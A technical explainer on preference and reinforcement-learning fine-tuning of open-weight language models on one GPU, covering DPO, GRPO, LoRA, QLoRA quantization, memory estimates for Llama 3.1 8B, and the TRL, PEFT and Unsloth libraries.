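# Preference and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning on a single GPU: LoRA, quantization, and who gains from them

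## Preference training on one graphics card: the methods and the software

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text using a large computing cluster, a stage called pre-training. This sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights using a much smaller set of data, for example to make the model follow instructions or solve more mathematics problems.

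Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and change it. For most people this is the only way to start, because only a small number of organisations have the means for pre-training (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). Fine-tuning used to be nearly as exclusive. Full-parameter training updates every weight and stores several further numbers for each one while it runs, so training a large model required a cluster. Free software now lets one person do a version of fine-tuning on a single graphics card (GPU), which has its own memory (VRAM). That person can train the model on preferences or automatic scores as well as on examples to copy.

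### Learning from examples, comparisons and scores

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The model is trained on prompts paired with good answers, which raises, token by token, the probability it gives to those answers. It learns to imitate its examples, including their faults. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a case where imitation is the wrong goal. If half of all people hold some misconception, a model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. They also note that people often find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an expert one.

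Preference training uses such judgements. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a person (or another model) preferred, and an answer that they rejected. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a round of SFT, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people will pick, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of its starting point, called the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and because the language model can otherwise collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on these pairs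 of answers, making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. The language model generates no text during this training.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates one or more answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. Code or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Someone has to write the scoring rule, but not example answers. Unsloth (2025), a maker of fine-tuning software, gives the example of a rule that awards one point for a correct answer and deducts 0.1 for misspelt words.

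For a long time, the standard algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an answer should score, and then favours answers that beat the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts at an arithmetic problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the other three less likely. If all four score 0, they all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

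These methods put different loads on a graphics card. SFT and DPO train on a fixed dataset, while GRPO must generate each answer before training on it. Generating the answers takes up much of the run time.

### LoRA: training a small correction

Almost all single-card work rests on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a conjecture: however complicated such a matrix is, the *change* that fine-tuning makes to it may be simple. The measure of simplicity is the rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix can act. A matrix of low rank is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and those two hold far fewer numbers than the full table. So Hu and colleagues left the original matrix W frozen and trained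 only the thin pair:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks a small rank r. The constant α scales the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. The trained matrices make up the adapter.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of around seven billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 weights, and full-parameter training would update every one. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or one for every 128 weights in the original matrix. The saving is the same for every other matrix of that size that receives an adapter.

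B starts at zero and A starts at small random values. Their product is therefore zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training changes it. If both matrices started at zero, they would stay there, because the gradient for each matrix (the signal that determines which way training moves a number) contains the other matrix as a factor. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) writes out these gradients.

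Because W is frozen, the optimizer, which sets the size of each update, stores records only for the adapter, and this accounts for most of the memory that LoRA saves. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, which DPO needs as its reference. After training, the user can either add the correction to W permanently, so that the finished model runs no slower than before, or keep the adapter as a separate file. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, would take up about 354 gigabytes with adapters, compared with about 35 terabytes as full copies.

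They tested the conjecture on GPT-3 and found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the model's matrices have a full rank of 12,288. Their tasks were typical of 2021 and included classifying sentences, turning questions into database queries and summarising short conversations. These tests don't show how far the result carries over to long chains of mathematical reasoning or to large bodies of new material.

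### Quantization: storing weights in four bits

LoRA reduces the number of parameters the card must train, but the frozen model still has to fit in memory. Quantization shrinks that model by storing each weight less precisely. Models usually come with 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 different patterns. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values.

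The software quantizes the weights block by block. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.14 and the permitted values are evenly spaced, with seven steps between zero and that maximum. Each step is then 0.02. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps from zero, so the software stores a 3 and later reads it back as 0.06. It also stores one number for each block, the scale, to turn steps back into weights. The error of 0.007 is permanent, and nearly every weight in the model has a similar error.

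*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) refined this scheme and combined it with LoRA. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA spaces the 16 values more closely there. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale, so an unusually large weight affects the precision of only its own block. The frozen model stays in 4 bits and the adapter in 16. To compute a layer's output, the software expands that layer's weights to 16 bits, does the multiplication and adds the adapter's contribution. The training signal passes back through the frozen weights but changes only the adapter.

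Earlier quantization methods worked for running a model but broke down in training, as Dettmers and colleagues note. A training step typically changes a weight by much less than the gap between two permitted values, so rounding would erase the change. QLoRA avoids this problem by keeping the rounded weights fixed and training a separate set that is not rounded.

### Which library does what

A single-card run usually uses several free libraries, which newcomers tend to confuse because one short script calls them all. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download, maintains three of them: Transformers, PEFT and TRL.

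In a DPO run, Transformers fetches the model and loads it into memory. If the user turns on the setting, bitsandbytes, the library through which Dettmers and colleagues released their 4-bit code, quantizes the weights as they load. PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) attaches a LoRA adapter of the chosen rank to the chosen layers and freezes everything else. TRL's DPO trainer then runs the training loop, computing the loss on a file of preference pairs and updating the adapter. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, the program saves only the adapter at the end, which takes up a few megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for the full model.

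For GRPO, the user replaces the file of pairs with a file of prompts and a reward function, and TRL's GRPO trainer handles the rest. The basic example takes about ten lines of Python, which don't show the generation of rollouts. For that step, TRL can use vLLM, an engine designed to generate text quickly for many prompts at once.

Unsloth replaces the slow parts of this stack and leaves the rest in place. The user loads the model through Unsloth's loader instead of the one in Transformers. Unsloth then swaps in hand-written GPU routines and its own code for the backward pass, the stage of training that computes the gradients, and the TRL trainer runs as before. Hugging Face's *Unsloth Integration* puts the benefit at up to twice the speed and up to 80 per cent less VRAM. Both figures are maximums, so actual gains may be smaller. For GRPO, the 80 per cent figure comes from Unsloth's own comparison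 with Hugging Face's software from early 2025, and TRL has changed a great deal since.

Unsloth also depends on TRL. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes how Unsloth and another project, Axolotl, had built directly on TRL's trainers, so renaming an argument or changing a default in TRL immediately broke other people's software. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment exactly should therefore record the version of every library it uses.

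### From LoRA to the current release

Hu and colleagues posted LoRA in June 2021, with big models on big machines in mind. It cut the GPU memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In May 2023, Dettmers and colleagues posted QLoRA, which they used to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte card. Ordinary 16-bit training of a model that size takes more than 780 gigabytes. The same month, Rafailov and colleagues posted DPO, which removed the reward model and the generation loop from preference training. QLoRA and DPO are theoretically unrelated, but together they made preference training feasible on a single card.

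GRPO followed in February 2024. Shao and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on mathematics, and the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. GRPO became more widely known when DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind that work, used it to train its reasoning model R1.

On 6 February 2025 Unsloth announced support for GRPO with LoRA and QLoRA, saying that GRPO had previously worked only with full-parameter training. It said its software could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 7 gigabytes of VRAM, whereas an earlier small-scale reproduction of DeepSeek's result had used two data-centre cards with a total of 160 gigabytes. Unsloth also promised that users could turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model at home, but its evidence was thin. It gave a sample answer from one model, which after 100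 training steps now showed its working and was correct. The announcement established that the training fits on a small card, but not how much such training can improve a model's ability.

Hugging Face released version 1.0 of its TRL library on 31 March 2026 and reported 3 million downloads a month. The release covered more than 75 methods, with stable trainers for SFT, DPO and GRPO. The package page now lists version 1.18.1. Its headline feature is a faster, asynchronous form of GRPO that runs generation and training at the same time. This needs two GPUs, one for each task, so anyone with a single card still uses the ordinary trainer, which alternates between generation and training.

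### What is lost, and who gains

Researchers differ on how much quality is lost by using LoRA and quantization. Dettmers and colleagues claim that 4-bit training with adapters matches full 16-bit training. In a review of several years of work on LoRA, He and colleagues write that the low rank often leaves a gap, particularly on complex tasks. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* agrees with a 2025 study from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which LoRA kept pace with full-parameter training when it was configured well and the adapter was large enough for the data. Results depend heavily on the task, the amount of data and how carefully settings such as the learning rate are chosen, so these positions conflict less than they seem to.

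Pre-training is still limited to a few organisations, but many more people can now change how a finished model behaves. Dettmers and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a way to add desirable behaviours or remove undesirable ones, but whoever runs the software decides which are which. A university group with one card can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and study what changed inside it, and someone else can use the same libraries to remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model.

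## Fitting the model into memory

A training run stops with an error if it needs more memory than the card has, so it helps to estimate memory use first. The example throughout is Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8.03 billion parameters. It has 32 layers, each with seven large weight matrices. An embedding table before the layers turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, and an output matrix after them turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Both are unusually big because the vocabulary has 128,256 entries.

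### Sixteen bytes per parameter

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model takes up 16 GB. Full-parameter training takes eight times as much. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gave the count that most people still use, which assumes mixed precision and Adam, the most common optimizer. In mixed precision, the GPU multiplies 16-bit numbers because that is fast, while the optimizer stores its own values in 32 bits. For each weight, Adam stores running averages of the gradient and its square, which it uses to set the size of each step. The optimizer also needs a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number.

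| What the card holds | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 16 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average of the gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Average of the squared gradient | 4 | 32 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Ordinary software could not train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a 32 GB card, even though the model's 1.5 billion parameters occupy only 3 GB. The items in the table take up 24 GB for this model, and the intermediate results of the computation need more than the remaining 8 GB.

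Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still adopts it item by item. Other set-ups use less. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 10 bytes per parameter for a version of Adam that keeps its two averages in 16 bits, which would be 80 GB for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which that count leaves out, brings the total to 96 GB. Both figures are far above the memory of any consumer card.

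### What LoRA removes

LoRA keeps the first row of the table, 16 GB of frozen weights, and needs the other rows only for the adapter.

A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices of every layer has 1.31 million parameters per layer and 41.9 million in total, about half a per cent of the model. At the full 16 bytes each, these parameters take up 0.67 GB. LoRA therefore needs just under 17 GB, compared with 128 GB for full-parameter training.

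Lowering the rank further saves little memory. Dettmers and colleagues measured an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the adapter took up 26 MB, while the gradients passing through the network on one short sequence took up 567 MB. They concluded that users can put adapters on every layer without using much more memory. Very high ranks do need significant memory, however. Thinking Machines Lab counts 0.70 billion adapter parameters for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256, which would take up about 11 GB at 16 bytes each.

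### NF4: sixteen levels and two layers of scales

The 16 GB of frozen weights now take up nearly all the memory used, and QLoRA shrinks them by storing them in a 4-bit format called NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat).

Dettmers and colleagues placed the 16 levels by dividing the area under a normal distribution, or bell curve, into slices of equal probability. Each level is halfway between two neighbouring slice edges, called quantiles, and the levels are then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Slices near the centre of the curve are narrow, so the levels are closest together around zero, where the gaps are about 0.08 to 0.09. The last positive gap, from 0.723 to 1, is more than three times as wide. NF4 has seven negative levels, zero, and eight positive ones, because a symmetrical set of 16 would have no exact zero.

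The software divides each block of weights by its largest absolute value, which serves as the scale, and rounds to the nearest level. In the earlier example of a block whose largest weight was 0.14, NF4 and evenly spaced levels compare as follows:

| Original weight | Read back with even spacing | Read back with NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.101 |

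NF4 is much better on the small weight and worse on the large one. This is worthwhile if small weights are far more common, as they would be if the weights roughly follow a bell curve. Dettmers and colleagues tested that assumption on each neuron in a 7-billion-parameter model. At a threshold where 5 per cent of neurons would fail by chance, 7.5 per cent failed, so the assumption holds for nearly all of the network.

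The scales take up room too. The seven matrices in all 32 layers hold 6.98 billion weights, or 109 million blocks. A 32-bit scale for each block adds half a bit per weight, about 436 MB altogether. Double quantization shrinks this by quantizing the scales themselves. The software groups 256 scales, subtracts their mean (they are all positive, so centring them makes better use of the available values), and stores each in 8 bits with one 32-bit scale for the group. The overhead is then

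8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight,

or about 111 MB. The saving of 325 MB is modest for this model. For one with 65 billion parameters it is about 3 GB, which can decide whether a run fits.

At 4.127 bits each, the weights in the layers take up 3.6 GB. The usual software leaves the embedding and output matrices in 16 bits. Because the vocabulary is so large, these matrices hold 1.05 billion weights and take up another 2.1 GB. They contain an eighth of the parameters but use more than a third of the 5.7 GB total. The adapter and its optimizer records raise the starting memory for a QLoRA run to about 6.4 GB. A later section covers how much the rounding reduces accuracy.

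Loading a model can take more memory and disk space than training it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that occupies about 18 GB of VRAM in 4 bits. The software creates the 4-bit version from the 16-bit files as it loads them, which temporarily takes roughly 80 GB of disk and ordinary RAM.

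### Activations and logits

The memory use described so far is fixed. The rest grows with the amount of text in each training step, and it causes runs that were estimated to fit to run out of memory.

Each layer of the network produces intermediate results, called activations, which the card has to keep in memory because the backward pass uses them to compute gradients. Freezing the weights does not remove this need, since the gradient of each adapter depends on the input its layer received. In Llama 3.1 8B, the widest activations have 14,336 numbers per token. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, one such activation takes up 117 MB at 16 bits, and three in each of the 32 layers would take up more than 11 GB.

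Gradient checkpointing avoids most of this. The card keeps only the input to each layer and discards the rest. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the software runs that layer forward again to recreate what it discarded. For 4,096 tokens, the inputs take up 34 MB per layer, or 1.1 GB for all 32, and the layer being recomputed needs a little over half a gigabyte more. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that GPT-2, with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens in each step, needs about 60 GB for activations without checkpointing and about 8 GB with it. They estimate that the extra forward pass adds 33 per cent more computation.

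Then there are the logits, the scores that the output matrix assigns to every entry in the vocabulary at every position. For one sequence they take up

4,096 tokens × 128,256 entries × 4 bytes = 2.1 GB.

Training also needs the gradient of the logits, which is as large as the logits themselves, and a careless implementation makes further copies. Two copies take up 4.2 GB, more than all the quantized layers of the model. *AQLoRA* (2026), which compares quantized forms of LoRA, measures this effect. Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini differed by 3.8 GiB in the memory they used for everything except weights. The paper attributes most of the gap to vocabulary size, which is 128,000 entries for Llama and 32,000 for Phi-3-mini.

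A QLoRA run on Llama 3.1 8B with one sequence of 4,096 tokens therefore needs about 12 GB, roughly twice the size of the quantized model. *AQLoRA* found a similar pattern on phi-1.5, another small Microsoft model. Quantization cut the weights by 55 per cent, from 2.64 to 1.18 GiB, but cut peak memory by only 22 per cent, from 5.18 to 4.05 GiB.

Temporary buffers and fragmentation also reduce the available memory, by amounts that are harder to predict. The buffers are created and freed during each step. Fragmentation can leave no free stretch of memory long enough for the next request; Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large runs fail with over 30 per cent of the memory still free. To handle short spikes in memory use, Dettmers and colleagues added paged optimizers, which move the optimizer's records to the computer's ordinary RAM when the card fills up and bring them back for the update.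 They found no slowdown on a 65-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16, but did not establish when paging does slow training down.

### What Unsloth's kernels and chunked losses change

The logits are the easiest of these memory uses to reduce, because they don't all have to be stored at once. The loss at each position depends only on the logits at that position, and the total loss is the sum over positions. The software can therefore compute the logits for 512 tokens, calculate their loss and gradient, and discard them before moving to the next 512. Each copy of the logits then takes up 0.26 GB instead of 2.1 GB, which reduces the total in the running example from about 12 GB to under 9 GB.

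*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Liger Kernel, a free library from LinkedIn that fuses the output matrix and the loss into one kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU), so the full table of logits never exists in memory. The guide credits Liger with up to 60 per cent less memory and 20 per cent higher throughput. Unsloth uses a related method from Apple called cut cross-entropy (CCE), together with its own form of gradient checkpointing.

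Unsloth's other main change is to write out the derivatives of the LoRA layers by hand. PyTorch, the framework underneath all these libraries, normally records each operation and works out the gradients from the record. Code written for one known formula can skip the record-keeping and multiply the matrices in a more efficient order. For example, B(Ax) and (BA)x are equal, but computing (BA)x requires building a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

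The documentation of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, describes the result as "0% approximation". This is a reasonable claim about the algebra, because splitting a sum into chunks, fusing operations and reordering multiplications do not change the loss function. But computers round numbers, and adding rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two runs with the same settings, one with Unsloth and one without, may therefore gradually diverge.

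Correct algebra also doesn't protect against bugs. *Chronicals* (2026) reports a benchmark in which Unsloth appeared to process 46,482 tokens a second while training a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradients, was zero, so the model was learning nothing. A valid Unsloth run in the same benchmark processed 11,736 tokens a second. *Chronicals* presents a competing framework, advertised as 3.51 times faster than Unsloth, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but it is still worth checking the gradient norm before trusting a reported speed.

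Unsloth reports that its software fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B twice as fast, with over 70 per cent less VRAM and room for 12 times as much text. It measured this using QLoRA at rank 32 on an 80 GB card. NVIDIA, which makes the cards, puts the speed-up over Hugging Face's Transformers at 2.5 times. Neither company is neutral, and independent tests are scarce. *Chronicals* includes a run with Hugging Face's software at 6,410 tokens a second, but it can't confirm that Unsloth is twice as fast because it used a batch size of 4, against 16 for the valid Unsloth run.

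The ordinary Hugging Face stack has better outside evidence. Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an RTX 4060, a consumer card with 8 GB of memory. Peak memory was 6.2 GB with one example per step and a limit of 512 tokens, and 8.1 GB, essentially the whole card, with two examples and a limit of 2,048. Few of the examples in the second run, if any, can have come near its limit, because it processed about 573,000 tokens in roughly 1,750 steps, an average of only 164 per example, and a run with the limit set at 1,024 processed exactly the same total. This casts doubt on Avinash's conclusion that the card can handle sequences of 2,048 tokens. The study does show how much memory a small model can use in practice. For comparison, Unsloth lists 3.5 GB as the minimum for QLoRA on a model twice that size.

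### Two thirds of the computation

LoRA saves memory and, at least in theory, computation. Thinking Machines Lab derives the computational saving by counting the multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) needed to process one token with an N-by-N weight matrix W.

Full-parameter training performs three operations of equal size:

- The forward pass computes the output, y = Wx. This takes N² multiply-adds.
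- The backward pass computes the gradient for the input x, which earlier layers need. This takes another N².
- The backward pass also computes the gradient for W itself, one number for each weight. This takes N² again.

LoRA skips the last of these, because W never changes. It still needs the other two, since the text has to pass through W and the training signal has to pass back through it to reach earlier adapters. The adapter's matrices A and B hold NR numbers each at rank R, and each requires three small operations of its own, so together they add 6NR. The comparison is therefore

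(2N² + 6NR) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2R/N.

With N = 4,096, LoRA takes 67.4 per cent of the compute of full fine-tuning at R = 16 and 79 per cent at R = 256. These figures exclude the attention step that compares tokens with one another, which takes the same compute under both methods and grows with the length of the text.

Gradient checkpointing narrows the compute gap between LoRA and full-parameter training. Both methods then run the forward pass twice, so LoRA performs three large operations for every four in full-parameter training.

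He and colleagues write that LoRA, contrary to popular belief, adds computation during training. It does add computation to the forward pass, which runs the adapter as well as W, but at ordinary ranks it can't add computation to a whole training step, because it skips the gradient for W, which would take far more computation than the adapter adds.

Their scepticism about speed is better founded. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, derived a similar two-thirds ratio and then timed real training steps on an A100, a data-centre card. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, with sequences of 1,024 tokens, the forward and backward passes took 437 milliseconds with LoRA and 343 with full-parameter training. LoRA took over a quarter longer despite doing less arithmetic. Ko attributes this to how GPUs work. They are efficient when running one large multiplication, but the adapter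 adds several tiny ones that run one after another, each with its own start-up cost, leaving much of the card idle. *ST-LoRA* (2026), a study of image analysis in agriculture, also found no clear reduction in training time.

Ko's timings cover only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and leave out the optimizer's update, where LoRA has far less to do. In a larger model, the skipped operation grows with N² while the adapter's work grows with N, so LoRA's relative speed should improve. But some overhead remains, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports about 15 per cent fewer tokens per second with LoRA than with full-parameter training at the same batch size on eight GPUs, with higher ranks slower still. Hand-written kernels like Unsloth's target this overhead, so a real speed-up over ordinary LoRA is plausible even without a neutral measurement of its size.

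### Which models fit on which card

Unsloth's list of minimum VRAM by model size gives 22 GB for LoRA and 6 GB for QLoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. After the weights and a rank-16 adapter are loaded, the LoRA figure leaves about 5 GB for activations, logits and buffers, but the QLoRA figure leaves nothing. Some other entries also look too low. The list gives 8.5 GB for QLoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model, but Qwen3-14B, whose vocabulary is even larger than Llama's, needs nearly 10 GB for its weights alone if the embedding and output matrix stay in 16 bits. It should still fit on a 16 GB card, as Qwen's documentation claims, but with less room than the list suggests.

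For LoRA and QLoRA, the table below shows the largest model size on Unsloth's list that leaves at least 2 GB of memory free. The figures for full-parameter training assume 16 bytes per parameter and exclude activations. All the figures assume short texts and a small batch. Reinforcement learning with GRPO needs more memory because the card must also generate answers. Unsloth's *Memory Efficient RL* puts the memory for generation at half of an 80 GB card in other frameworks. The relevant size for a mixture-of-experts model is its total number of parameters, because all of them must fit in memory even though each token uses only some. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

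A model slightly too big for a card may still run with paging. Dettmers and colleagues needed paged optimizers to train a 33-billion-parameter model on 24 GB. The 128 GB machine in the table is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer whose processor and GPU share memory, so the operating system uses some of it. Llama 3.1 8B fits on every machine in the table with QLoRA, and on those with at least 24 GB with LoRA. Full-parameter training doesn't fit on any of them, because it needs 128 GB before counting activations, which is all the memory the DGX Spark has.

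| Memory | Example | Full-parameter training | LoRA, 16-bit weights | QLoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | NVIDIA T4 | 0.5B (8 GB) | 3B (8 GB) | 14B (8.5 GB listed, 10 GB or more likely) |
| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | 1B (16 GB) | 8B (22 GB) | 27B (22 GB) |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 1.5B (24 GB) | 11B (29 GB) | 40B (30 GB) |
| 80 GB | H100 | 4B (64 GB) | 32B (76 GB) | 90B (53 GB) |
| 128 GB | DGX Spark | 7B (112 GB) | 40B (96 GB) | 90B (53 GB); the next size listed, 405B, needs 237 GB |

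## Training on preference pairs with DPO

A DPO run needs only a fixed file of preference pairs, so the user's work is mostly preparing the data, choosing a few settings and checking the result. At each training step, the software takes a batch of pairs, measures how much the probability of each answer has changed since training began, and computes the loss from those changes.

### The loss, worked through on one pair

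The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That number is too small to handle conveniently, so the software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. An answer of a few hundred tokens often has a log-probability of minus a few hundred, and raising the log-probability by 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

Write Δ₊ for the change in the preferred answer's log-probability, measured against the reference model, and Δ₋ for the same change in the rejected answer. For one pair, the loss in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to TRL's DPO code, is

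loss = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the user sets. An answer's implicit reward is β times its change, and the margin is the difference between the two rewards.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. The preferred answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying the changes by β gives rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474. Before training, both changes were zero, so the loss was −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693.

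The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. In that model, σ(margin) is the probability that a rater picks the preferred answer, so training has raised that probability for this pair from 50 to 62 per cent. A pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − σ(margin). This factor was 0.5 at the start, is now 0.38, and would be about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right.

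The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected answer's by 10, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474.

### One model in two roles

The loss uses two log-probabilities for each answer, one from the model being trained and one from the reference model. The simplest way to compute them is to keep both models on the GPU, but for Llama 3.1 8B, the second copy would take up another 16 GB.

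LoRA makes the second copy of the model unnecessary, because the software can run each answer through the same model with the adapter on and again with it off. The *disable_adapter* function in PyTorch's torchtune library does this switching, and its documentation gives DPO as the example. The extra pass takes time but little memory, because no backward pass follows it, so the GPU can discard its activations straight away.

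Full-parameter training can also avoid keeping a second copy of the model in memory, though its gradients and optimizer state still take up much more memory than LoRA's. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so TRL has a setting that computes them once for the whole dataset before training starts. This setting also saves time in LoRA runs of several epochs (passes through the dataset), because each pair needs only one reference pass in total.

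A preference pair needs more memory than an SFT example because it contains two answers, which TRL processes together. At TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens per sequence, a batch of one pair can hold 2,048 tokens. By the previous section's arithmetic, a QLoRA run on Llama 3.1 8B then needs about 9 GB, plus up to another gigabyte for the logits of the reference pass, so it fits on a 16 GB card. Ordinary LoRA can need more memory than estimated, because TRL loads the weights in 32 bits if the user passes it a model's name without setting a precision. The weights then take 32 GB instead of 16 GB.

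Unsloth publishes a single-GPU DPO script that loads a 4-bit chat model and attaches a rank-64 adapter. An early version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* advertised Unsloth as twice as fast with 60 per cent less memory, but the benchmark table beneath that claim showed a speed-up of 1.88 times and a memory saving of 11.6 per cent on an A100, and 1.55 times and 18.6 per cent on a T4. Unsloth has changed since then, but it is still worth measuring the saving before relying on it for a DPO run.

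### When the reference is the wrong model

Most people run SFT first and DPO second, and on a single card they often use LoRA for both. If they load the original model with its SFT adapter and continue training that adapter with DPO, switching the adapter off to get the reference model also removes the SFT. DPO then uses the original model as the reference, without any warning, when it should use the model as it stood after SFT.

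Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 60 and that of the rejected answer by 40. If the original model is the reference, the margin at β = 0.1 is already 2 before DPO begins. The loss is 0.127 and the weight on the pair is 0.12 instead of 0.5, so DPO makes little use of a pair from which the model has learned nothing yet. If SFT had favoured the rejected answer by the same amount, the loss would start at 2.13 and the weight at 0.88. In both cases the weight depends on how SFT happened to shift the two answers. The restraint on drift is also wrong, because it holds the model close to the original, which may never have learned to answer questions.

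Hugging Face described three ways to get the right reference:

- Load two complete models, each with the SFT adapter. This works but wastes memory.
- Merge the SFT adapter into the original weights and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the SFT model. Merging into 4-bit weights has complications of its own.
- Load the SFT adapter twice under different names, train one copy and use the other as the reference. The extra memory is about the size of one adapter, which is 84 MB for the rank-16 example in the previous section.

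Unsloth's script avoids the problem because it starts from a finished SFT model. According to the current TRL documentation, if no separate reference model is given, the trainer uses the model's state before DPO training as the reference. That should work for a model that already has an SFT adapter, but a hand-written training loop or an old version of TRL may switch the adapter off instead.

Running an evaluation in TRL before the first update is a quick way to check the reference model. With the right reference, the rewards should be zero and the loss should be 0.693. Any other result means that the reference and the starting model differ. The test doesn't catch a failure to load the SFT adapter, because the reference and the starting model are then the same wrong model.

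### Data, β, learning rate and length limits

Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, for example, is a 7-billion-parameter chat model made by training an SFT model, itself trained with QLoRA, for one epoch of DPO. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the answers. At the end of training, the loss on held-out pairs was 0.547, and the preferred answer had the higher implicit reward in 74.2 per cent of those pairs, a measure called reward accuracy.

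The Zephyr run used eight GPUs, but a model of this size in 4 bits doesn't need them. Each GPU processed four pairs at a time and accumulated gradients over two rounds, which made 64 pairs per update. One GPU can also reach 64 by processing four pairs at a time over 16 rounds. The updates will match apart from rounding, but the run will take longer. The step counts imply about 61,000 pairs. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on a single 40 GB A100, and their runs of 11,200 pairs took between 60 and 90 minutes. At that rate the Zephyr run would take about five and a half to eight hours, depending on the length of the texts.

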